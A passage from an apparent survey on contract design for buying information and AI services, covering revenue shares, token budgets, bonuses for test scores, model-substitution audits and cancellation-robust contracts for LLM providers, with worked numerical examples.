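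Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, shows that a company in this position may do better by launching some products it would otherwise shelve, because a launch reveals whether the expert was right. In the launch example, the company could ignore one in every hundred "don't launch" recommendations, chosen at random. It would pay the expert 3,200 if that launch failed, and nothing for the other ninety-nine recommendations. His average pay would fall back to 32, and the test launches would cost the company 1 on average, so it would keep 67 instead of 52. But the expert has to trust the company to carry out the tests and to pay him 3,200 after a launch that lost the company 200.

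The company can also use a noisy signal of how the shelved product would have done. Suppose a rival's sales correctly indicate the state of the market 70% of the time. The company could pay about 46 for a successful launch and the same for a "don't launch" that the rival's sales support. The average payment would be 39, and the company would keep 61. Xia proves that even a very noisy signal can motivate research if it carries some information about every state, although the cost rises as the signal gets noisier.

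### When the principal knows more about the cost

Many economic models of buying information assume that the principal knows what each study costs, so she can design a contract for the particular job. In *Buying Opinions* (2022), Whitmeyer and Zhang show that she can reach the first best with a risk-neutral expert if information is cheap enough, if she doesn't ask him to learn too much, or if she can impose large enough penalties. The 16% share in the launch example relies on a large penalty, since the expert risks losing 32.

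When the penalties have to stay small, the best contract in these models usually isn't a share. Zermeño Vallés considers a gambler who hires an expert on a Celtics-Lakers basketball game. The odds may make the Lakers the better bet even when the Celtics are more likely to win. A share of the winnings would tie the expert's pay to the bet, but the best contract typically lets him recommend a bet on one team but choose to be paid only if the other wins. The gambler gets good advice, and the expert's pay depends on how well he predicts the winner.

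Wu (2026), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, studies an expert who estimates a number, such as next week's electricity demand, for a principal with a fixed budget. For the most common patterns of error, the best contract pays the whole budget if the estimate is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. This is true for any cost of precision, but the cost determines how close the estimate must be. *Principal and expert agent* (2004) finds conditions under which pay rises with results but is flat over some ranges, like the payoff of a stock option. It also shows that limited liability can distort the decision itself. For example, an agent who prepares a bid for a supply contract may bid lower and more safely, or higher and with more risk.

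A principal who doesn't know the cost may still have a prior, meaning a probability for each possible cost. If every cost from 0 to 100 is equally likely in the launch example, the expert does the study with probability α when offered a share α, and the company then keeps 100(1 − α). The best share is again one half, and the company expects 25 out of an average first best of 50. If the cost is instead 16 with probability 90% and 51 otherwise, the company should offer 16%, which brings it 75.6 on average, compared with 45 from a half share.

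So a good prior can be worth a lot. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that a principal can often form one, since she would need probabilities for everything the expert might be able to learn and for the cost of learning it. Even with a prior, finding the best contract may take too much computation. They leave open how much she could gain on average by using a prior.

Competition can also reveal what information costs. In *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2014), experts bid for the right to receive the full value of their information, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If two experts could do the launch study at costs of 16 and 30, they would bid 84 and 70. The first would win and make a profit of 14. The company would get 70, which is 20 more than it would keep with a half share, without knowing either cost. But the company needs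 an expert who can pay 70 in advance and cover the loss if the launch fails, and a rival who is nearly as good. If the rival's study cost 95, the company would get only 5. The company also hires only one expert, so it can't combine findings from several.

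## How do accuracy and surplus trade off when the provider runs a language model?

A provider that runs a language model can adjust its effort more finely than the expert in the launch example, because it can choose how long the model reasons before answering, and longer reasoning usually produces more correct answers. The provider's share of the revenue therefore determines how accurate the answers are, how much the provider spends on computing, and how the two sides divide what is left.

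Sreenivas and Larson work out this trade-off for a provider that privately chooses the model and the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it can use on each question. The client sees only how many answers are right. A provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper model, a practice that *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) calls model substitution. The closest earlier work, *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024), lets the provider choose among three sizes of one model, but not how long each should reason.

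### How many tokens a share buys

Sreenivas and Larson assume that accuracy rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off:

accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here x is the number of tokens per question, M is the highest accuracy the model can approach, in percent, and k measures how fast it gets there. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 to the client, so that each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 per question, and let c be the provider's cost per token on the same scale. With a share α, the provider earns αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx per question. Its best budget follows in four steps:

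1. One more token raises accuracy by Mke^(−kx). The provider collects the fraction α of that and pays c, so it stops when αMke^(−kx) = c.
2. The first token adds the most, Mk. If αMk is less than c, even that token doesn't pay, so the provider does nothing unless its share exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Sreenivas and Larson call τ the activation threshold.
3. Above τ, the equation in step 1 gives x = ln(α/τ)/k.
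4. With that many tokens, accuracy is M(1 − τ/α).

So the provider always stops short of the ceiling M, by a fraction τ/α, and doubling its share halves the shortfall.

One of the models in the paper is Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta with three billion parameters. Sreenivas and Larson estimate M = 82 and k = 0.00473 for it on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and set its cost at 0.02 per token. At that cost, a correct answer is worth as much as 5,000 tokens, and τ is about 0.052.

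The client keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α). A larger share raises accuracy but leaves her a smaller part of it, and the two effects balance at α = √τ, which is about 0.227 here. The figures below are arithmetic from the paper's parameters:

| Share α | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Computing cost | Surplus | Client keeps | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 140 | 39.7 | 2.8 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1.2 |
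| 0.227 | 313 | 63.4 | 6.3 | 57.1 | 49.0 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 480 | 73.5 | 9.6 | 63.9 | 36.8 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 627 | 77.8 | 12.5 | 65.2 | 0 | 65.2 |

### Why the client settles for less accuracy

When the client pays the share of revenue that is best for the client, the provider's answers are right 63% of the time, although 78% accuracy would create more surplus. The provider stops at 313 tokens, where one more token would add 0.088 points of accuracy. That gain is worth more than four times the token's cost, but the provider would receive only 0.02, which just covers the cost.

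The client wants those extra tokens but can't pay for them separately because she doesn't see them. She can only raise the share, and she then pays the higher share on the 63 points of accuracy she was already getting as well. Raising the share from 22.7% to 50% would increase accuracy by 10 points and her payment by 22 points.

Because she prefers a low share, the two sides lose 8.1 of the possible 65.2 in surplus, or about 12%. This loss equals the provider's profit at that share, but Sreenivas and Larson note that the equality comes from the exponential curve and doesn't hold for hidden-action problems in general.

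The highest possible accuracy isn't efficient either. A provider that receives the whole value of the answers stops at 627 tokens per question, because each further token costs more than the value it adds. Raising accuracy from 77.8% to 81% would take another 305 tokens per question, which would cost 6.1 and add 3.2 in value, so surplus would fall to 62.4.

An experiment in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) has the same trade-off in a different setting. Su gave two language models 60 tasks of the kind a personal assistant does. A policy that allotted more computing raised the success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Success per unit of cost fell, and Su calculates that it would have risen only if the original success rate had been below 21% (roughly 1/4.8). Surplus could still have risen. The policy adds an average of 0.4 successes per run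 and 3.8 times the original cost, so it raises surplus when a success is worth more than 9.5 times the original cost of a run.

### The same formula as the safest share

The client's payoff has a familiar form. Since Mτ equals c/k, it can be written as

(1 − α)(M − (c/k)/α)

Carroll's guarantee for a client who doesn't know all of the agent's options was (1 − α)(E − c/α), where E and c are the expected output and cost of an action she knows he has. If M replaces E and c/k replaces the cost, the two formulas are identical, so both lead to a square-root rule. For Llama 3B, c/k is 4.2, and √(4.2/82) is again 0.227.

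This formula resembles Carroll's only in its algebra. In Carroll's formula, c/α is the most that output could fall short if the agent used a method the client hadn't thought of. For the language model, (c/k)/α is the shortfall the provider chooses, from a curve the client knows. The shortfall has this form because, on an exponential curve, the gain from the next token is proportional to the remaining gap. A differently shaped curve would give a different rule.

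So a client who fears that the provider has an unknown shortcut, such as a store of answers to similar questions, has to use Carroll's formula instead of √τ and apply it to what she knows the model can do. The known action that gives the best guarantee is to spend 400 tokens, which costs 8 and gets about 70% of answers right. She would then offer a 34% share and be sure of keeping at least 30, whatever else the provider can do. The 23% share guarantees her 28, so she gives up little protection in this case by ignoring possible shortcuts.

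### When the provider has a cheaper model

Suppose the provider also has Llama 3.2 1B, which has a third as many parameters. Its ceiling on MATH is only 50, but it costs 0.005 per token, a quarter as much. Its k is 0.00529, so its activation threshold is 0.019.

At a share α, the most the provider can earn with a given model is M(α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)). The cheaper model becomes profitable at a lower share, so it earns more at first. But as the share rises, the profit from each model grows at a rate equal to that model's accuracy, so the better model's profit eventually catches up. Sreenivas and Larson prove that the two profits cross at most once after both models become profitable. For the two Llama models, the formula gives a crossing at a share of 0.223. The client already wanted to pay 0.227, at which the provider earns more with the better model, so the cheaper model would make no difference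 to her.

It does make a difference once start-up tokens come in. A model has to write out part of a solution before it has any chance of reaching the answer, and tokens spent up to that point earn nothing. Sreenivas and Larson, who call them burn-in tokens, estimate 177 per question for the 3B model and 134 for the 1B model. At the assumed prices, they cost 3.5 and 0.7. Since this is a fixed cost, it doesn't change how many further tokens the provider buys, but it makes the larger model less attractive, and the provider now switches only at a share of 0.367. (The rounded parameters in the paper give 0.363.) The rest of this table is again arithmetic from those parameters:

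| Share α | Model used | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Surplus | Client keeps | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | 1B | 509 | 43.1 | 40.6 | 37.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.227 | 1B | 604 | 45.8 | 42.8 | 35.4 | 7.4 |
| just under 0.367 | 1B | 695 | 47.4 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 13.9 |
| 0.367 | 3B | 592 | 70.5 | 58.6 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 3B | 804 | 77.8 | 61.7 | 0 | 61.7 |

A client who overlooked the 1B model would offer 23% of the revenue, expecting 63% accuracy and a payoff of 49, but she would get 46% accuracy and a payoff of 35.

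A higher share makes the provider use more tokens even when it doesn't switch models, whereas with the consultant, a higher share between switches gained the client nothing. Her payoff from a given model therefore rises until the share reaches √τ, then falls. Her best share for a model is √τ if the provider would use that model at that share, and otherwise the nearest share at which it would. For the 1B model this is 13.7%, which leaves her 37. For the 3B model it is 36.7%, which leaves her 45, so she offers 36.7%.

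The provider's option to use a cheaper 1B model makes the client worse off but the answers more accurate. If the provider had only the 3B model, the client would offer 23% of revenue and keep 49, accuracy would be 63%, and surplus after start-up costs would be 53.6. Because the provider could switch to the 1B model, the client has to offer 36.7%, and the higher share also leads the provider to use more tokens. Accuracy rises to 70%, surplus to 58.6, and the provider's profit from 4.6 to 14.0.

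A client who could check which model she was getting would therefore use the check to pay less. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that looks for answers the advertised model would be unlikely to write. When a provider used a substitute for one request in ten, an audit of 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. If a client could rely on such an audit and insist on the 3B model, the share would influence only the token budget, so she could go back to offering 23%. She would gain 4.4, and accuracy would fall by 7 points.

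### Which model is worth using

A revenue share can lead the provider to use the more accurate model only if that model also creates more surplus when run efficiently. If the provider prefers the cheaper model even at a share of 1, where it keeps the whole surplus, it prefers that model at every lower share too.

In one of Sreenivas and Larson's pairings, the more accurate model leaves less surplus. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason at length, can reach 75% accuracy on MATH, compared with 50% for Llama 1B, but it needs 982 start-up tokens and improves slowly after that. At the paper's price of 0.0075 per token, its efficient budget is nearly 3,600 tokens per question, which gets 66% right and leaves a surplus of 39. Llama 1B's efficient budget is under 900 tokens, which gets only 49% right but leaves a surplus of 45. The provider wouldn't choose the DeepSeek model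 at any share, and neither would a planner who cared only about surplus.

The provider also may not use the model with the lower price per token. In one pairing, Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, costs the same 0.0075, while the DeepSeek model costs 0.005. But Gemma's first useful token adds more than two and a half times as much accuracy as DeepSeek's, so its activation threshold is lower, 0.046 against 0.083. Its ceiling is also higher, and the provider uses it at every share that makes any work worthwhile.

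With three or more models, the provider may skip one, as the consultant skipped the medium study. Sreenivas and Larson give an example with ceilings of 10, 11 and 50 and activation thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The middle model has a higher ceiling than the first and a lower threshold than the third, but no share makes the provider use it. Any share high enough to make the provider prefer the middle model to the first also makes it prefer the third to both.

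### How much depends on the price

Sreenivas and Larson fixed the cheaper model's cost at 0.005 in every pairing. For most pairings, they then chose the other cost so that a switch would occur at some share. The 36.7% for the Llama pair is therefore sensitive to the price they picked and shouldn't be read as an estimate of what any client should pay. If a 3B token cost three times as much as a 1B token instead of four, the switch would occur at 24% under the same formulas.

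If the 3B model cost five times as much as the 1B model, the provider would switch to it only at a 49% share of the revenue. The client would keep 36.2 by offering that share and 37.2 by offering 14% and getting the 1B model, so she would offer 14%. A modest rise in the 3B model's price would therefore reduce accuracy from 70% to 43%. Surplus would be 40.6, compared with 57.8 if the provider used the 3B model.

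The value of a correct answer matters even more. Both costs are measured relative to that value, so a more valuable task has the same effect as cheaper computing. If all costs fall to a tenth, the switching share also falls to a tenth, but the client's preferred share √τ falls only to about a third. For valuable tasks, she therefore prefers to pay more than the switching share, and the provider doesn't switch to the cheaper model. If a correct answer were worth 50,000 tokens instead of 5,000, the provider would switch to the 3B model only at shares below 4%. The client would offer 7%, get 76% accuracy, and keep 71 out of a first best of 79. At 5,000 tokens, she keeps 45 out of 62.

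### What the experiments found

To estimate the curves, Sreenivas and Larson ran six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 2,962 MATH problems of medium difficulty and the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. They had each model answer every question once and recorded how many tokens each answer used. They defined accuracy at a budget x as the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly with no more than x tokens. The exponential curve with start-up tokens fits these data closely, with a typical error between 0.4 and 2.2 percentage points. The error is largest for Llama 3B on MATH.

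They then tested whether a provider that didn't know the curves could find its best response. The provider's part went to a bandit algorithm, a program that tries out options and gradually favours those that have paid best. In each of 2,000 rounds, or episodes, the program received a random share, picked one of two models and one of 21 token budgets, and had the model answer 16 questions. Its reward was its share of the accuracy minus the cost of the tokens. After training, Sreenivas and Larson looked for the share at which it changed models:

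| Questions | Models | Predicted switch | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| MATH | DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| MATH | Gemma E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| MATH | Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 1B and 3B | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma E2B and E4B | 0.339 | 0.286 |
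| MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma E4B | 0.410 | 0.409 |

Across the ten pairings with a predicted switch, the largest error is 16%. Some of the error comes from the coarse set of token budgets and the small batches of questions. In the four pairings where the theory predicts that the provider always uses the same model, the program learned to do so.

Errors of this size can reduce what the client keeps. If she offers the predicted 36.7% to a provider that has learned to switch at 40.9%, she gets the 1B model and keeps 30. If she offered 41%, she would get the 3B model and keep 42, so she does better to offer somewhat more than the formula recommends.

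The program's agreement with the theory is partly a result of its design, because it represented each share by α and ln α, the same terms that appear in the theoretical profit formula. A simpler program without this help showed similar trends, but Sreenivas and Larson trained it for 5,000 rounds. All the runs used a single random seed. The results support the claim that the exponential curve describes these models well enough to predict a profit-maximiser's choices, but they aren't evidence about how commercial providers behave.

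In another test, a second bandit algorithm played the client against a provider that had finished learning. It chose one of 21 possible shares in each of 3,000 rounds. For the Llama pair, it settled close to the theory's recommended share, and the other pairings gave similar results.

Sreenivas and Larson also replaced the provider's algorithm with larger language models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B and DeepSeek R1 70B. Each was given a description of the task, the two Llama models and their costs, along with the results of its last 20 decisions, and was told to maximise profit. Over 200 rounds, all three chose the 3B model more often as the share rose, but Qwen and DeepSeek chose it too often at shares where the 1B model would have earned more. All three also set token budgets below the optimum, and these budgets stopped rising above the switching share. A client facing such a provider would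 get less accuracy for her share than the formula predicts. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the controller, which could be substantial when a 70-billion-parameter model controls one with three billion.

These controllers at least responded to the share, but in Su's experiment, adding persuasive talk of incentives to a prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. The results are compatible because Sreenivas and Larson's controllers could act on the share by choosing a model and a budget. A share changes accuracy only if it reaches whoever makes those choices.

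### How far the curve carries

The theory depends on the shape of the accuracy curve. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, use nearly the same curve for a service whose users pay by the token, and tests with two compact reasoning models on five mathematics and science benchmarks support it. Their version adds a baseline, the accuracy of answers given without reasoning. This baseline would lower the best revenue share, because the client would be paying a percentage on accuracy that takes no reasoning to produce. They also count the time users spend waiting. A provider paid only for accuracy ignores this time, so where delay matters, even a share of 1 would lead the provider to set too large a token budget.

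The curve can be much flatter for other tasks. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that accuracy on two sets of routine mathematics problems hardly changed between a limit of 256 thinking tokens and no limit. For such work, a share large enough to cover the cost of the first 256 tokens achieves nearly all the accuracy available, and a larger share mainly transfers money to the provider.

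Accuracy can also fall when a model reasons for too long. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced models to keep reasoning after they had tried to finish. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, the extra reasoning turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies in which accuracy likewise rises, peaks and then declines. Sreenivas and Larson's curves could not have shown a decline, because a correct answer that takes 300 tokens also counts as correct at every higher budget. This omission matters little for their theory. A provider that pays for its own tokens would spend more and earn less past the peak, so it has no reason to go that far if it knows where the peak is.

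A bigger simplification is the assumption that the provider pays for the whole token budget on every question, even when the language model finishes early. If the provider paid only for the tokens used, a large budget would cost less than assumed, and the provider would probably choose a larger one. Costs are also harder to predict outside benchmarks, and under a revenue share the provider bears that risk. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varies widely and is hard to predict, even for simple problems.

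To find the 36.7% share, the client must also know both models' curves and what each token costs the provider. That is realistic for models that anyone can download and run, but less so for a provider's private system. A client who didn't know the costs might offer a half share instead. In the Llama example, she would get 74% accuracy and keep 37, which is 8 less than if she knew the costs.

The client must also be able to tell which answers are right. MATH and MMLU-Pro come with answer keys, so a program can mark every answer, and in the basic model this marking is free. Adding a fixed marking cost doesn't change the best share as long as the work is still worth buying. Sreenivas and Larson leave for future work tasks with no answer key, where correctness and value both depend on the client's own judgment. Su adds that their contract covers a single task, so it doesn't account for the provider's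 hope of being hired again. A provider that wanted to keep a client might use more tokens than its share alone would justify.

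## Should measured accuracy be paid by a share or by a bonus?

A client who lacks an answer key for the whole job usually has to test a sample of the work and pay based on the score. The score depends partly on luck, so a careless provider sometimes does well and a careful one badly. The client can pay a share, meaning a fixed amount for each correct test answer, or a bonus for reaching a set score.

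### Paying for each correct answer

Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, consider a client who hires a provider to collect data and train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. She can't see how many training examples, n, the provider collects. Expected accuracy follows a learning curve:

accuracy = 1 − θ − d/n^p

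θ is the error that would remain even with unlimited data. The term d/n^p is the additional error from having limited data, and p sets how fast it shrinks as n grows.

Suppose θ = 0.1, d = 5 and p = 1/2. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the client, and each example costs the provider 0.00025. The efficient number of examples is then 10,000. They cost 2.5 and give 85% accuracy, so the first-best surplus is 82.5.

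Ananthakrishnan and colleagues recommend a share α = 1/(p + 1)^((p+1)/p), which is 8/27, or about 30%, when p is 1/2. It brings the client a fraction 1 − α of the first best, for the following reason:

1. At the efficient number of examples, the data cost p times as much as the additional error takes away. The first best is therefore 1 − θ minus p + 1 times that error.
2. A provider with a share below 1 collects less data. At the recommended share, the additional error is exactly p + 1 times what it would be at the efficient number.
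3. The value of the classifier then equals the first best, and the client keeps the fraction 1 − α of it.

In the example, the provider collects 4,444 examples, accuracy is 82.5%, and the client keeps 58. The guaranteed fraction is 70% when p is 1/2 and 75% when p is 1. It never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, however slowly the curve rises.

A client who knew the whole curve and the provider's cost would do better by offering about 5% and keeping 73. The recommended share is higher because it also has to attract a provider whose data are expensive. If each example cost 0.128, about 500 times as much, the provider would just break even at 30% and would refuse anything less.

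The formula doesn't contain θ, so the client doesn't need to know the best attainable accuracy, which she could hardly find out without training a good classifier herself. In the example, the same 30% share brings her at least 70% of the first best if the best attainable accuracy is above about 11%. She does need to know p and what accuracy is worth to her.

The client doesn't need a large test either. Under a share, the provider cares only about its expected score, so any estimate of accuracy that is right on average (unbiased) is enough. The client could test a single random case and pay 29.6 only if the classifier gets it right. At 82.5% accuracy, the provider would expect to receive 24.4, the same as with a thousand cases. This assumes the provider doesn't mind the risk and hasn't seen the test case.

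When the data cost too much for this share to work, the client can offer a menu of accuracy targets, each with its own payment. Suppose the best attainable accuracy is 90% if the task is easy and 80% if it is hard, and only the provider knows which it is. Reaching 85% on the easy task or 75% on the hard one takes 10,000 examples, which cost 2.5, so the client might offer 2.5 for either target. But a provider with the easy task can reach 75% with 1,111 examples and keep most of the money. To get that provider to aim for 85%, the client has to pay 4.72 for it. She can lower that payment by asking for less than 75% on the hard task, because the provider then gains less by pretending that an easy task is hard.

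### Ten test questions

A share also pays for correct answers that take no effort. Suppose a provider can run a good model that answers 80% of questions correctly, or a free one that answers 50% correctly. The good model costs 30 for the whole job, and the client tests ten questions. Each of these contracts makes the good model just worth running:

| Contract | Highest payment | Average payment for the good model |
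|---|---|---|
| 10 for each correct answer | 100 | 80 |
| Bonus for 7 or more correct | 42.4 | 37.3 |
| Bonus for 8 or more correct | 48.1 | 32.6 |
| Bonus for all 10 correct | 282 | 30.3 |

The good model gets at least seven right 88% of the time, and the free model 17% of the time. A bonus of 42.4 for getting at least seven right therefore pays a provider about 30 more on average for running the good model than for running the free one. A bonus for a perfect score has the lowest average cost, but an honest provider would go unpaid about nine times in ten.

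*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a client who wants the most accurate classifier she can buy on a fixed budget, and who therefore cares about the highest payment a contract might require. The paper proves that when the provider has two options, the cheapest contract by that measure pays the whole budget for every score that is more likely under the better option, and nothing for any other score. In the example, the lowest score that earns the payment is seven.

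Like a statistician testing a hypothesis, the client sees a score and has to judge which model produced it. With a bar of seven, she pays 17% of the time when the provider uses the free model and refuses to pay 12% of the time when it uses the good one. The required budget is the difference in cost between the models divided by 1 minus the sum of these error rates, or 30/0.707 = 42.4. A classic result by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson identifies the test with the smallest sum of errors. Saig and colleagues show that the cheapest contract pays the full budget when that test picks the good model and nothing otherwise.

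A longer test reduces the errors, which makes the bonus cheaper. With one test question, the bonus has to be 100 and the contract is the same as the share. The bonus falls to 42.4 with ten questions and to just over 30 with a hundred. The share costs 80 on average however long the test is.

A bonus is harder to set when the provider has more models to choose from. If the provider also has a medium model that answers 65% correctly and costs 13.5, it will use that model under the 42.4 bonus, because it gets at least seven answers right about half the time. In an example with the same proportions, Saig and colleagues find that no single bar is optimal. The cheapest contract here pays 33 for seven correct answers and 43.7 for eight or more. The best single bonus pays only slightly more, at 45.2, whereas a share would have to pay 11 per correct answer, or up to 110.

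A bonus for clearing a single accuracy bar is optimal when higher scores always indicate more effort and the chance of clearing the bar rises more and more slowly with cost. Saig and colleagues tested simple contracts on a public database of learning curves for training sets of 16 to 32,768 examples. A single bar was optimal in more than 85% of cases, and restricting the client to simple contracts generally raised her budget by less than 1%.

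The budget depends on how easily the client can detect effort as well as on what the effort costs. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, a neural network and a method based on decision trees each needed about 23,170 examples to reach 94% accuracy. But delegating the decision-tree method required a budget larger by about 100,000 times the cost of one example, or over four times the cost of all the data. At 74% accuracy, where both methods needed 362 examples, the decision trees were slightly cheaper to delegate.

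### When the client misjudges the scores

Whether the 42.4 bonus works depends on the whole distribution of scores. Suppose the free model still averages five correct answers but is better at some subjects than others, so it scores seven on half of all tests and three on the rest. It now earns the bonus half the time, so the provider makes an average of 21.2 at no cost. The provider would make only 7.3 after costs with the good model, so it runs the free one. A payment of 10 per correct answer still works, because the averages haven't changed.

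If each model got either all ten questions right or all ten wrong, but the averages stayed the same, the bonus would have to be 100, as large as the highest payment under the share. This all-or-nothing pattern is also the worst case that made a share the safest contract for a client who knows only averages.

Both contracts can fail if the client is wrong about the good model's average accuracy. If she believes it answers 90% correctly, she would offer a bonus of 34.3 for eight correct answers, or a share of 7.5 per answer. Either way, the provider would run the free model. If she believes the good model answers only 75% correctly, she would offer a bonus of 49.7 for seven correct answers. She would then get the good model but overpay by about 6 on average.

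Saig and colleagues found the same asymmetry when the client estimated the learning curve by extrapolating from a small pilot set. Underestimating the curve reduced accuracy gradually, but even a slight overestimate made accuracy collapse, because the provider gave up on the bonus and used the smallest possible dataset. When the estimate was good, delegation was worthwhile because a client with up to 1,000 pilot examples obtained a classifier trained on roughly 10 to 30 times as many examples as she had.

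### When the client does not know the provider's costs

The client may also not know how much the provider saves by using a cheaper model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* looks for the cheapest contract that works for any saving up to a known limit. In the three-model example, suppose she knows only that a cheaper model saves at most 30. The medium model might save the whole 30, so she has to offer 72.1 for eight or more correct answers, up from 43.7 when she knew the costs. The share would have to rise from 11 to 20 per answer.

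The link to hypothesis testing still holds, but one test now has to distinguish the good model from every alternative. The budget is the largest possible saving divided by 1 minus the sum of the test's error probabilities against the alternative hardest to distinguish from the good model. A less reliable marker, human or automatic, therefore makes the contract more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

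The paper applies this to Llama 2 and CodeLlama, two families of models from Meta, each in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the costs raised the necessary payment for the largest model by 14.7% and 14.9%. The increase is small because both smaller models save almost as much as each other. The easier set required higher pay, since the three models' success rates were closer together. (Each program either passes its tests or fails, so a share and a bonus coincide here.)

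The paper also covers conversations that another language model, GPT-4, scored from 1 to 10. If the client wants the lowest average payment, not knowing the costs raises it from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens, or 15%. If she wants to limit the highest payment, not knowing the costs raises that payment from $6.16 to $6.63, or 7.6%, although the paper reports 1.7%. To limit the highest payment without ever paying less for a better score, she should pay nothing for the worst score, a base rate for middle scores and extra for the best. The dollar figures are rough because they are based on estimates of electricity use.

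### When the client can leave at any time

Each of these contracts fixes the length of the test in advance, but users of AI services can often cancel whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can make an otherwise effective contract fail. The paper uses results from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repair tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model from Anthropic, solved 61% of them at $27.03 per task, and the still older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05.

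Suppose the client pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider collects one payment whichever model it runs, and expects to spend $44 to produce a success with Opus but only $16 with Sonnet, so it runs Sonnet however large the payment is. A revenue share has the same effect when every solved task is worth the same. If the client needs only one solution and doesn't mind failed attempts, this incentive is right, because Sonnet also creates more surplus. The share gives the provider the wrong incentive when failures take up the client's time or money and the payment doesn't account for it.

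A contract that pays only for an unbroken run of successes fails if the client leaves after the first failure. The provider then never gets paid, so it runs the cheaper model.

Velasevic and colleagues' contract pays a fixed sum when the client leaves, if the record so far is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. For these two models, that means a success rate of at least about 55.5%. To find the sum, they take every rule the client might use for leaving and divide the provider's saving from cheating by how well the resulting records distinguish the two models. The client must promise the largest of these figures.

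Suppose there are at most three tasks. If the client always stays for all three, a bonus of $351 for two or more successes is enough. If she instead leaves after the second task whenever one has succeeded and one has failed, the bonus is paid only when the first two tasks both succeed, which happens 37% of the time with Opus and 25% with Sonnet. The two models' expected costs differ by $48.10, so the bonus has to be $48.10/0.1221 = $394, the most that any rule for leaving requires.

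Velasevic and colleagues call the ratio of these two bonuses, 1.12, the price of robustness. For contracts of 25 to 200 tasks, they find that this ratio rises with the maximum length. They calculate the sum by working backwards from the last task, which is quick for pass-or-fail results because only the numbers of successes and failures matter.

The contract can have harsh results for individual clients and providers. A client who leaves after one successful task owes the full $394 for work that cost $27, and one who leaves after a single failure owes nothing. Velasevic and colleagues assume a single payment at the end for simplicity, and suggest that discounts and refunds could spread it out. The client can also agree to withhold payment only when the evidence against the provider is stronger. This limits an honest provider's chance of going unpaid, no matter when the client leaves, but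 raises the price further.

If the client doesn't know how often each model succeeds, she can audit the provider by making imaginary bets against it. Before each task, she stakes part of an imaginary fund on the score falling below the average the provider promised, and she refuses to pay if the fund grows past a limit. She sets the limit in advance so that a provider that keeps its promise has only a small chance of going unpaid. The audit uses only the observed scores, but she still needs the models' costs and success rates to calculate how large the payment must be.

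The contract is designed to deter only one named alternative. In one test, Velasevic and colleagues designed it to make a provider prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it also deterred every other Claude model on the leaderboard. But they show with invented figures that a contract can deter one model and fail to deter another that is both less accurate and more expensive. The required payment also depends heavily on the gap in success rates, and on 50 tasks, a gap of 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

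### A fixed budget or a fixed value

*Delegated Classification* favours a bonus partly because its client can't use money she doesn't spend. With a budget of 50 for the ten-question test, she could pay at most 5 per correct answer, which is half of what she would need to pay to get the good model, but she can afford the 42.4 bonus. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' client values each unit of money she keeps as well as each point of accuracy, so she would rather accept a less accurate classifier than pay too much for the last few points.

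The budget is only part of the explanation. The bonus also costs less on average because the client knows what scores to expect and which model she wants. In the data collection example, a client with a precise test and full knowledge could pay 2.5 for 85% accuracy and keep 82.5, compared with 58 under the recommended share.

But suppose the best attainable accuracy is 80%, not the 90% the client assumed. Under the bonus, the provider can't reach the 85% target, so it collects no data and she gets nothing useful. Under the 30% share, it still collects 4,444 examples, accuracy is 72.5%, and she keeps 51. The share is safer here because the provider can choose any amount of data, so it has a reason to improve the classifier even when the target is out of reach.

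## What if the result cannot be observed, or only at a cost?

A client who pays for correct test answers needs someone to mark them. Marking takes time and money, mistakes happen, and a provider may learn what impresses the markers. Some advice has no correct answer to mark against.

### When the measure is noisy

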